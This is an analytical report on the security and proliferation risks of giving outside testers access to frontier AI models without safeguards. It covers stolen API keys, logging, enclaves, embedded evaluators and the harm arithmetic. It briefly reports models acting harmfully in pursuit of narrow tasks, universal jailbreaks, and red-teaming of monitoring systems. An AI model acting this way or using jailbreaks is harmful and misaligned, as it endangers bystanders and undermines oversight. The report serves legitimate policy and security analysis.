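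An automated test can't tap a device, so it sends a string of characters, usually called an API key, with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and the thief who stole from METR took one. METR routes access to models through a gateway on its own network that checks a token on every request. If the developer's key stays on such a gateway, researchers never have to hold it, and someone who steals from a researcher gets only a token that doesn't work outside METR's network.

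These measures don't stop an insider from logging in and letting someone else use the session. According to one account, the group got into Mythos Preview this way.

Narrow permissions limit an account to what its user needs. METR keeps some keys behind internal barriers, including keys to models that a government has restricted. A developer can apply the same principle by giving each test its own key, which opens only one model. Separate keys might have limited the Mythos breach to a single model.

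Automatic expiry closes forgotten accounts and limits how long a stolen key is useful. A key stolen at a random moment will keep working for half its full lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 12 hours for a one-day key. METR shortened the life of its credentials after its two incidents. Expiry doesn't stop a thief who controls the machine that receives new keys. METR's attacker had installed a backdoor on the researcher's server and could have collected each new key as it arrived. Very short-lived keys also inconvenience testers, because a four-day test will stop partway through if nobody renews them.

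### Logging, query review and limits on volume

Logs can record usage data, such as the time and length of each request and the network address it came from, and content, meaning the prompts and answers. Usage data can expose a thief who sends too many requests or connects from the wrong place, and content can expose one who asks about the wrong subject.

A thief's requests are harder to spot on a tester's account than on an ordinary one. Suppose a small customer averages 100 requests a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 30, and the developer sets an alarm three standard deviations above the average, at 190. On an average day, a thief who adds more than 90 requests will set it off. If a tester averages 50,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 20,000, the same rule puts the alarm at 110,000, and a thief can add up to 60,000 requests on an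 average day without setting it off. Something similar happened at METR, where some staff also couldn't see from the usage dashboard when the account was hitting its limits.

The content of prompts is also hard to judge. A question about growing a dangerous virus is a warning sign when it comes from most users' accounts, but biology testers ask such questions routinely. Testers may also run through thousands of prompts systematically, which looks much like distillation. To tell theft from testing, a reviewer has to compare the prompts with the test plan, so the developer needs a copy of it.

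Someone also has to respond to each alert. METR's monitoring software escalates any alert that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. A thief sending one request a second could collect 43,200 answers in that time.

A fixed daily limit works even if no one notices a theft, but it also restricts the tester. If a model succeeds on half its attempts at a task, 400 attempts give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A limit that allows only 100 attempts doubles the margin to about 10, which could hide a real difference between two models.

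The tester and the developer could also compare how many requests each has counted. If the tester's gateway recorded 5,120 requests on Tuesday and the developer received 5,140, somebody else may be using the key. The developer would not have to read any prompts. Failed and repeated requests would make the counts untidy, and the method would miss a thief who worked through the gateway. Even so, it would take little effort, and it would expose a thief who asks only 20 questions a day, which is too few to set off an alarm on volume.

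### Contracts, breach notice and security checks

A contract can't prevent a theft, but it can require testers to report a breach within hours, so that the developer can quickly cancel the keys and warn its other testers. OpenAI didn't hear about the UK AISI incident for six days. Hurel and colleagues also want contracts to protect researchers who act in good faith from legal liability, which might make testers more willing to report their own mistakes.

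One recommendation is that developers assess a tester's security before granting access. A tester can offer evidence such as METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*, in which an independent auditor examines the security of METR's Inspect Action platform. A Type 1 report covers the design of an organisation's controls at one moment, whereas a Type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period of months. The audit also did not protect METR against the theft of March 2026, because the researcher's rented server was not part of the audited platform. METR had published a list of its security measures only weeks before the theft, and both the list and the audit report could be accurate without covering that server.

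Security checks favour well-funded testers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*, and can afford a security lead and outside consultants. A university group with a good biology test and three staff probably can't. If developers set the same standard for everyone, they may end up with a few large testers that all work in similar ways. A small group could instead run its test on the systems of a better-protected organisation.

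### One engagement from application to shutdown

Suppose a testing organisation applies for four weeks' access to a helpful-only model so that five named researchers can run a biology test. The developer vets the five and checks the organisation's security. The two sides agree on what the test will cover, where the transcripts will go and how fast each must report a breach. The developer then sets up an account that gives text-only access to one model, accepts requests only from the tester's network and allows 10,000 requests a day. On day 1 it issues an API key that expires at the end of day 28, and the tester stores the key on its gateway.

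On the evening of day 14, somebody steals the key. What happens next depends mostly on how the thief uses it.

| What the thief does | What the measures achieve |
|---|---|
| Uses the key from a computer at home | The service refuses the request, because it comes from the wrong network, and can alert both sides |
| Sends as many requests as possible through a tester's infected computer | The daily limit caps the loss, and the researchers notice when their own requests start to fail |
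| Asks the model for help with hacking | A reviewer can spot the change of subject, but only if somebody reads the prompts |
| Asks 20 biology questions a day from the tester's network, bypassing the gateway | Only a comparison of the two sides' request counts is likely to reveal it |
| Asks the same 20 questions through the gateway | Probably nothing reveals it before the key expires |
| Waits until day 29 | The key no longer works |
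| Ignores the key and copies the saved transcripts | The developer's controls have no effect |

The thief who works through the gateway would have 280 answers by the end of day 28. Breaking into the tester's network and staying there unnoticed takes more skill than the METR thief needed, so the measures do make an attack harder. They work better against opportunists than against a state or a patient criminal, who is also more likely to know what to ask.

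To shut down access, the developer has to let the key expire and delete any fine-tuned copies and saved sessions, and the tester has to destroy the transcripts or move them somewhere safer. Somebody also has to make sure that nothing comes back. After the warning in May, METR switched off nearly all its public services, including the one with the fault that exposed its database. A few days later it put that service back online without having noticed the fault.

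### What the logs reveal about the tester

Content logs protect the developer by showing it the tester's questions and methods and giving it an early view of the findings. The developer could train its next model on the questions, as it could with fine-tuning data, and the test would then measure memory rather than ability. It could also see a bad result coming and prepare a reply before the tester had written anything down. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, used a "semi-private" set of questions for OpenAI's o3 rather than their fully private set, because questions sent through a developer's interface might leak.

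Bucknall and colleagues compare the situation to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. The company's cars detected official test conditions from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and then ran their emission controls differently. An AI developer would not need a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

They define the conflict with sets. Let *S*(dev) be what the developer wants to keep secret and *N*(dev) what it needs to know about the tester. Let *S*(tester) and *N*(tester) be the same for the tester. A **mutual privacy problem** exists when

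*S*(dev) ∩ *N*(tester) ≠ ∅ and *S*(tester) ∩ *N*(dev) ≠ ∅

Each side needs information that the other wants to hide. The tester may need details of the model's training to interpret a result. The developer needs to be sure that nobody is misusing the account, and the obvious way to check is to read the tester's prompts.

How much testers need to keep their prompts private from the developer depends on the test. Testers who attack a model's safeguards normally want the developer to see the successful prompts so that it can block them. Privacy matters much more for an exam with reusable questions or for a government's secret questions about weapons. Logging can also increase the risk of proliferation, because storing every answer a helpful-only model gives to a biology tester creates a second copy of the dangerous transcripts that someone could steal.

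Some developers offer *zero data retention*, a promise to keep no record of a customer's prompts and answers. METR's description of its key categories mentions public models with this setting, so at least one tester has used it. Bucknall and colleagues object that a tester has no clear way to verify the promise. Without a record, the developer also can't find out after a theft what the thief asked. It would know that the thief had sent 280 requests but not whether they concerned school biology or a pathogen.

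Developers may be able to improve tests if they can watch them. After an early audit by ARC, the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but suggest that developers could give testers more access and information instead, even if testers then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. That duplication is reasonable to accept for an independent result, but the approach requires developers to be generous with access, and testers have little power to demand it.

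For most tests, dividing the logs is the sensible compromise. The developer keeps the usage data and compares its request counts with the tester's, while the tester keeps the content and hands it over if there is reason to suspect a theft. This protects the tester's questions from routine inspection, though the developer could still secretly read them as they arrive. It doesn't protect against a dishonest tester, who could alter the content first.

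### Secure enclaves and other tools for mutual privacy

A secure enclave is protected hardware that can let a developer and a tester run a test without having to trust each other. UK AISI used one for a biology test of an Anthropic model. Before either side sends in anything secret, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program running inside, and both sides check that it matches the program they agreed on. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. Only the agreed output leaves the enclave.

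An enclave's protection against proliferation depends on what it releases. If it releases only a score, a thief with the tester's credentials gets nothing that would help make a weapon, and no dangerous transcript exists outside the enclave. But the tester can't read the answers, and so can't tell whether the model was unable to answer, refused, misunderstood the question or was marked wrongly. Experts also can't explore a scenario with the model, because they need to read each reply before writing the next prompt.

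If the enclave releases full answers, the tester can work normally, but so can someone with stolen credentials. The developer is also less able to notice the misuse than with an ordinary interface, because the enclave hides the prompts. Enclaves therefore protect weights and test questions well, but they reduce the danger from stolen credentials only when the tester doesn't need to see full answers.

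Enclave technology is further along for short tests like UK AISI's than for anything else. Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration that could run only a predetermined benchmark and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) review the technical protections for remote testing and also have reservations about their readiness. Hurel and colleagues still recommend enclaves in 2026, but their recommendation doesn't show that developers can already offer them for a month-long test or a large fine-tuning job.

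Cryptographic methods are less advanced. Researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the underlying information, to design audits that hide the model from the auditor. Bucknall and colleagues found that the designs they reviewed assume the developer can see the whole audit. They knew of no work on cryptographic guarantees that an interface's operator isn't logging a tester's prompts.

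Another proposal is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells the developer and the tester only what each needs. This requires no new technology, and a government body could perhaps serve as the intermediary for private testers. The difficulty is political, because developers would have to give up some control. Limiting what each side learns helps security, but the intermediary would hold both sides' secrets, making it a more attractive target than either.

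### Evaluators inside the company

Another approach is to have testers work at the developer's site. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this to remote testing when evaluators need to look deeper than a model's answers. In October 2026 Anthropic went further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They work on company hardware in company offices, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

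Two earlier stays were shorter. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, in work published in March 2026. Another METR employee did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, in work published in October. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses, which suggests that outsiders can improve a developer's security as well as endanger it.

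#### Effect on proliferation risk

When testers work inside the developer, a thief has fewer places to steal from, because the testing organization need not keep an API key on its gateway or transcripts on its servers. The developer manages the testers' laptops, can monitor them as it does its employees' and can close every account at once. The METR key theft could hardly have happened in the same way, because a researcher using a company laptop with no exportable key would have had no key to put on a rented server.

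But someone with an employee's access may learn much more than someone with only a password to a helpful-only model. Besides what the model will answer, they may learn how the company trains its models, how much computing it uses and where its defences are weak. METR puts architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category, above keys to models without safeguards. People keep this knowledge after their access expires.

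METR's work with other developers adds to the risk of espionage. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. An organisation with people inside several of these companies would be an unusually valuable target for a spy, even if it kept the teams apart. METR separates its sensitive projects internally, and a developer could also require a waiting period before the same person worked for a rival.

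Embedding testers probably reduces the risk that a stranger uses a dangerous model, but increases the risk that a rival or a foreign state learns how to build one. For biological weapons the first effect matters more, since a terrorist has little use for training secrets. A state with its own AI industry may value those secrets more than a few hundred answers that safeguards would block. Developers can limit the exposure by granting access to each system separately. A team testing for biological risks needs the model and its safeguards, but has no obvious need for the company's training code.

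#### Effect on independence

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its stated reason for embedding them is that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions.

Apollo Research argues for outside review of how models come to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals. A third party can examine sensitive internals and publish only its conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing its secrets. Evaluators can also pool expertise across developers. Apollo Research thinks this works only if such reviews become normal practice, rather than something one cooperative company agrees to. It sells evaluations, so it would benefit if they did.

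METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic gives an idea of what outsiders get to read. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that even they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

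Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the result, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Such heavy redaction is not inevitable. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text.

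Redaction did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator dependent on Anthropic would probably have left that out. METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free model credits from Anthropic, as it does from other developers. Such credits can be worth a lot of money, as the theft in March showed.

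When an evaluator publishes only its conclusion, readers have to take its judgement on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, and that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. This is a serious objection, and it applies fully to judgements about a company's research or the motives of its models, where the withheld evidence may be most of the argument. It is weaker for dangerous-capability tests, because the evaluator can publish scores and methods and withhold only the hazardous answers.

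Embedded evaluators also depend every day on the developer's laptops, accounts and goodwill, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation for frontier developers cover outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. A legal duty would make it much harder for a company to remove an unwelcome evaluator, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted requirement might reverse today's imbalance and force developers to grant access on terms that put their models at risk.

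## How much risk testers add to what already exists

Each additional tester gives thieves another target, however good its security. A developer that would trust one organisation with a model without safeguards may therefore refuse to trust fifty. Whether it should refuse depends on how fast the risk grows with the number of testers, and on how many other people can already do what a thief would do with a tester's access.

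### The arithmetic of many holders

If each of *n* independent holders has the same chance *p* of losing its access during a year, the chance of at least one loss is, as before,

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody has measured *p*, so the values in this table are invented.

| Holders | *P* if *p* is 1% a year | *P* if *p* is 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% |

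Security measures that cut *p* from 1% to 0.2% would make 50 holders about as risky as ten were at 1%. But if those 50 holders kept their access for five years, the chance of at least one loss would climb back to 39%, which is a good reason to end access after each test.

In practice, holders differ in how careful they are, and the least careful can account for most of the risk. If four testers each have a 0.2% chance of a loss and a fifth has a 5% chance, *P* is 5.8%. Without the fifth tester, it is 0.8%. A developer worried about the number of testers would reduce the risk more by turning away the one badly protected applicant than by halving the group.

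### Shared suppliers

The formula assumes that one holder's loss doesn't affect the chance of another's. That assumption is seldom safe, because testers often use the same contractors, software and cloud services. The Comet thief got 29 keys from one break-in, and the group that got access to Mythos Preview combined information from one supplier with a login from another. Mistakes can spread in the same way. All four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 happened in tests that a single evaluation partner had built.

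If a shared supplier has a chance *q* of a breach that exposes every tester, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)^*n*

If five testers each have a 0.2% chance of a loss of their own, and a supplier has a *q* of 3% (an invented figure), *P* is 4.0%. Without the supplier, it would be 1.0%. If all five testers halve their own risk, *P* falls only to 3.5%, and no change to their own systems can bring it below 3%.

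Shared weaknesses do not always raise *P*. If 50 holders each have a 1% chance of a loss, and all of that risk comes from one platform they share, *P* is 1% rather than the 39% it would be if their risks were independent. But when the platform fails, all 50 suffer a loss at once. Either way, the average is one loss every two years. A single shared weak point is therefore better if most of the harm comes from the first leak, but its worst case is much worse if each additional thief adds to the damage.

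### From a loss to a harm

Most thieves who get hold of a tester's access will not cause a disaster with it. The expected harm in a year is roughly

*E* = *P* × *m* × *H*

where *m* is the chance that a thief seriously misuses the access before the developer cuts it off, and *H* is the size of the resulting harm. Misuse of answers that the thief saved before the cut-off has to count towards *m* too.

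The type of access affects *m* more than anything else. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a thief has a 0.01% chance each day of causing serious harm. Over *t* days, *m* is 1 − 0.9999^*t*. That is 0.01% for a stolen key that works for one day, 0.2% for one that works for three weeks, as METR's did, and about 31% for weights that the thief keeps for ten years. With five testers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a loss, the yearly chance of serious harm is about 1 in 10,000 if thieves get keys that work for three weeks, and about 1 in 67 if they get weights.

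Assuming a constant daily chance of harm is crude. A thief who needs one recipe may get it on the first afternoon, and faster detection would then hardly help. Using averages also ignores differences between thieves. For example, 99 thieves out of 100 might want only free computing and get caught after three weeks, while the hundredth has a 1% chance a day of doing serious harm and goes unnoticed for six months. Multiplying the average daily chance by the average time gives an *m* of about 0.23%. Working it out thief by thief gives 0.84%, nearly four times as much, because the dangerous thief also goes unnoticed for longest. Any estimate based on the clumsy thefts that have been discovered will probably be too low as well.

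*H* should include only harm that the thief could not have done by other means. Developers' staff, selected customers, people who jailbreak public models and users of open-weight models can all already get some of the same abilities.

### Developers' own staff

Models without safeguards exist inside the company whether or not any tester receives one. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing in which Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said of models inside the laboratories that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this had potentially contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not name one. OpenAI has confirmed that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test from which its models reached Hugging Face, and its monitoring did not flag what the models were doing.

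If 1,000 employees can use such a model and each has a hypothetical 0.1% yearly chance of losing or leaking access, *P* is already 63%. Adding five testers at 1% each raises it to 65%, an increase of less than two percentage points. But *P* understates the risk testers add because it ignores every loss after the first, and the second thief may be much more dangerous than the first. The testers add 0.05 expected losses a year, however many employees have access.

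Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that technical, physical and legal safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to about the level that employees already pose. They added that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, because developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. But they were unsure whether a developer could make auditors follow its rules as reliably as its own staff without the backing of outside law.

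The comparison with staff holds best for testers who work on the developer's premises and equipment. It is weaker for those who connect from outside, because METR's losses came from a rented server and a badly configured database, and an employee's good character doesn't show that another organisation's machines are secure. A developer also has to accept the risk from its staff because it can't build a model without them, but it can do without outside testers, so it has to ask whether they are worth even a small added risk.

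### Customers in restricted programmes

Testers seem to account for very little of the risk that models will be used for hacking, because some customers already receive models that the public cannot use. Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations and, by one estimate, thousands of people. Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards to approved customers. A developer that gives this many people access can hardly refuse a team of five testers because of the risk of adding more people, unless it has a particular reason to distrust them.

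Those programmes are mostly for cybersecurity, where defenders need to see what an attacker could do. Far fewer customers have a legitimate use for a model that will explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If a developer makes a helpful-only variant for a biology test and gives it to nobody else, the testers account for all of the risk outside the company. The same is true of any model during the few weeks when testers have it and customers don't yet. It is also true of unscreened fine-tuning, which these programmes are not known to include.

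Customers also provide income for the developer and make software more secure for the public, while testers provide information about the model. A fair comparison would be based on each group's risk relative to its benefits. The developer may not be the best judge of this, because it earns money from customers.

### Jailbreaks of public models

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its own safeguards, usually through the wording of a prompt. Anyone with an account can try one, and some work very well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that one of them found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models. These jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public. Another universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's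 flagship, to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used it.

When a universal jailbreak is circulating, a stolen helpful-only model adds little. If the jailbroken public model gives a criminal 80% as much help as the helpful-only one, only the remaining 20% belongs in *H*. Anyone who reads about the jailbreak can also use it, whereas normally only one thief or a small group uses a stolen key.

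But many jailbreaks are narrower. One might work for some hacking requests but nothing else, and the study found universal jailbreaks in only half of the models it tested. A jailbreak also leaves the developer's account monitoring in place, and the long, contrived prompts it often needs can attract attention. A thief using a tester's helpful-only model can ask a harmful question plainly, on an account where such questions are routine.

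Developers can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, but they don't always make reporting one easy. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would explain step by step how to build a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both have professional reasons to want better reporting, but the exclusions are in the companies' own rules. If a jailbreak goes unfixed for months, users of the public model can get much of what a thief could get from a tester, and the developer then has a weak case for citing proliferation risk to refuse the tester access.

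### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Users can cheaply remove their refusals and run them without monitoring, so no one can control how their capabilities are used. A stolen key to a closed model therefore adds only the capabilities that open-weight models lack. If a tester wants access to last year's closed model, the best open-weight models may already match it.

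A small difference in test scores can be large in practice. Suppose a closed model gets each step of some dangerous project right 80% of the time, and an open model 70%. If the project has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it, the closed model gets through all ten about 11% of the time and the open one about 3%. The gap is narrower for a user who can recognise a failed step and repeat it.

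The comparison with open models also fails for any ability that the newest model is the first to have. Testers ask for access largely to find out whether such abilities exist, so the developer has to decide whether to grant it before anyone knows how far its model is ahead of the open ones.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing testers this access also carries a risk, because a test run through safeguards may miss a danger that later does harm. Casper and colleagues made this argument in 2024. Prompting can reveal a model's faults but cannot prove it has none, since nobody can try every prompt. Filters prevent an auditor from examining the model separately from its protections. Safety training may suppress a harmful ability without removing it, so a jailbreak or a little fine-tuning can restore it. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to fine-tune models themselves, using the developer's own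 code and settings, which may have taken weeks or months to get right.

They reviewed what different methods can find and did not count the dangers that real audits had missed. At the time, outside auditors of leading closed models had only black-box access, as far as was publicly known. Developers have since begun to supply helpful-only models, which addresses part of the complaint, but not the part about fine-tuning.

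*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Querying a system avoids some of the risks of deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. That may be enough to check whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. But querying the public version is not enough to test for dangerous capabilities, because the people of most concern will not use the system as the developer delivers it.

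Charnock and colleagues point out that ordinary customer accounts also limit the number of requests. Tests that start after release cannot affect the decision to release.

The hacking tests of 2026 are the best recent example of what safeguards can hide. If UK AISI had left the cyber safeguards on in its July exercise, it would probably have seen blocked requests and learned much less about what Mythos 5 would do. It would also have been testing something different from what Mythos 5's customers use. Anthropic concluded that the UK AISI incident and the earlier ones revealed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier documents, but the test showed much more clearly where they could lead. The drawback is that the test also exposed people who had no part in it to the model's actions.

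In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 assessment that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough, and put less weight on safeguards or safety training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Safeguards can cause a test to underestimate a model's ability. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, such a test removes the main reason for reassurance.

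The review is limited evidence for giving testers deeper access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, call their review relatively lightweight, and did not identify a dangerous ability that testing with safeguards on had missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public did lead the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but they reached that view by reading confidential documents alone, which did not require giving anyone a dangerous model.

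### Weighing the two risks

The benefit of deeper testing also depends on a chain of probabilities. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that a new model has a seriously dangerous ability, a 10% chance that the developer's own tests miss it, a 50% chance that five outside testers then find it, and a 5% chance that their finding prevents a disaster. Multiplying these invented figures gives the testers about a 1 in 8,000 chance of preventing a disaster. If that disaster would be as bad as one caused by a thief, the benefit slightly outweighs the 1 in 10,000 risk from stolen keys.

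The result depends heavily on how good the developer's own tests are.

| Chance that the developer misses the ability | Chance that outsiders prevent a disaster | Compared with a 1 in 10,000 risk from stolen keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 | Access is clearly worthwhile |
| 10% | 1 in 8,000 | Roughly even |
| 1% | 1 in 80,000 | Access is not worthwhile |

Giving testers the weights would not be worthwhile in any of these cases, since that risk was about 1 in 67. Different invented numbers would change all the results, so the table is not enough to decide whether a developer should grant access. It does show that two people can agree about how secure testers are and still disagree about access, because only one of them trusts the developer's tests.

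Going from five testers to fifty could at most double the 50% chance that somebody finds the missed ability, but it would raise the chance of a loss about eightfold if each tester has a 1% chance of one per year. This favours using a few strong testers for each subject over a large programme. A single tester for all subjects would be too few, because a virology team, for example, is unlikely to notice a new skill at hacking.

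### Relying on the developer's own tests

Refusing outside testers does much less harm if the developer itself builds a helpful-only variant, fine-tunes it hard and reports the results honestly. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss. But outsiders then have to trust that the developer tried hard enough and reported everything important.

They have some reasons for doubt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a company may avoid documenting a danger because the record could later help people who sue it. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on alignment tests because it behaves well or because training taught it to do well on such tests. Even a careful developer can argue badly from its own results. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion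 that the risk was low.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. They note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who break into a client's systems at its request to find weaknesses. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would do some of the auditing. The precedents are also better evidence about protecting trade secrets than about protecting the public. A penetration tester who loses a client's file mainly harms the client, whereas the loss of a helpful-only model could harm people who never agreed to the arrangement.

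Outside access reduces the need to trust AI companies but doesn't eliminate it. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Charnock and colleagues mention one stopgap, in which OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. More access may not bring certainty. After months of unusually deep access to Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence it had seen but could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

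Spot checks could make the developer's own tests easier to trust at little risk. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities. AI testers could visit a developer and repeat a random sample of its tests on its own machines, with no key or transcript leaving the building. If the developer had misreported 5% of its results, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one error about 95% of the time, provided each repeat gave a clear answer. Testers who only repeated old tests would miss any danger the developer never thought to look for, so they would also need time on the same machines to run their own.

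## How the objection changes as models become more capable

A more capable model changes every term of *E* = *P* × *m* × *H*, the expected yearly harm from testers' losses. Thieves have more reason to target it, so the chance of a loss, *P*, rises unless security improves too. They need less time to do serious damage before the developer cuts them off, which raises *m*, and each success does more harm, which raises *H*. But a stolen model's lead over open-weight models doesn't last, and finding a danger before release is worth more when the danger is greater. The objection to access gets stronger only if the expected harm grows faster than the value of the testing.

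### The Zero Energy test

The best recent measurement of this change comes from a hacking test with the safeguards off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, with no human help. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route for the model to find, but the designers knew of none in this one.

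*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs at the test, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. As recently as April, UK AISI could say only that the best model it had tested could attack small, weakly defended networks.

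The result has several limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- UK AISI switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the public version.
- The range had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.
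- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

The lack of a security team may matter most. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The large advance in breaking into systems apparently came with almost no improvement in staying hidden. However, UK AISI describes its result as a floor on the model's ability, because passing a test doesn't show how much harder a test the model could pass.

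### What a stolen credential would be worth

Someone who stole a key to the variant that UK AISI tested could connect it to their own tools, and the tester's sandbox would not restrict them. A black market for ordinary access already exists. The NCSC says that attackers use cheap open models or "illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The price of a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, gives a rough idea of what a key to a stronger variant might be worth. The head of one testing company told Axios that a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. If a successful run against a real target produced something worth $50,000, an attacker who paid $168 a run would break even with one success in about 300 runs. A thief who charged the runs to the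 tester's account would profit from any success. The thief who stole METR's key in March used about $600,000 of free credits, enough for almost 3,600 runs at $168 each. A 1% success rate would yield about 36 finds, worth about $1.8 million in total.

These sums probably overstate the value. Real networks have people defending them, breaking into one does not always produce a saleable flaw, and a large supply of new flaws would lower the price. OpenAI also supplies a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users through a programme called Daybreak, and one of those customers may be easier to steal from than UK AISI. Even so, a key to such a variant could plausibly be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to a criminal, and more to a government.

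### Harder-working thieves and shorter attacks

Such prices would justify a serious attack on a tester, and AI also makes the attack cheaper. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported an NCSC official's warning that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, but added that attacks had not yet risen as fast as software patches. By late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, though it said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. For now, a tester with good basic security can still keep most attackers out.

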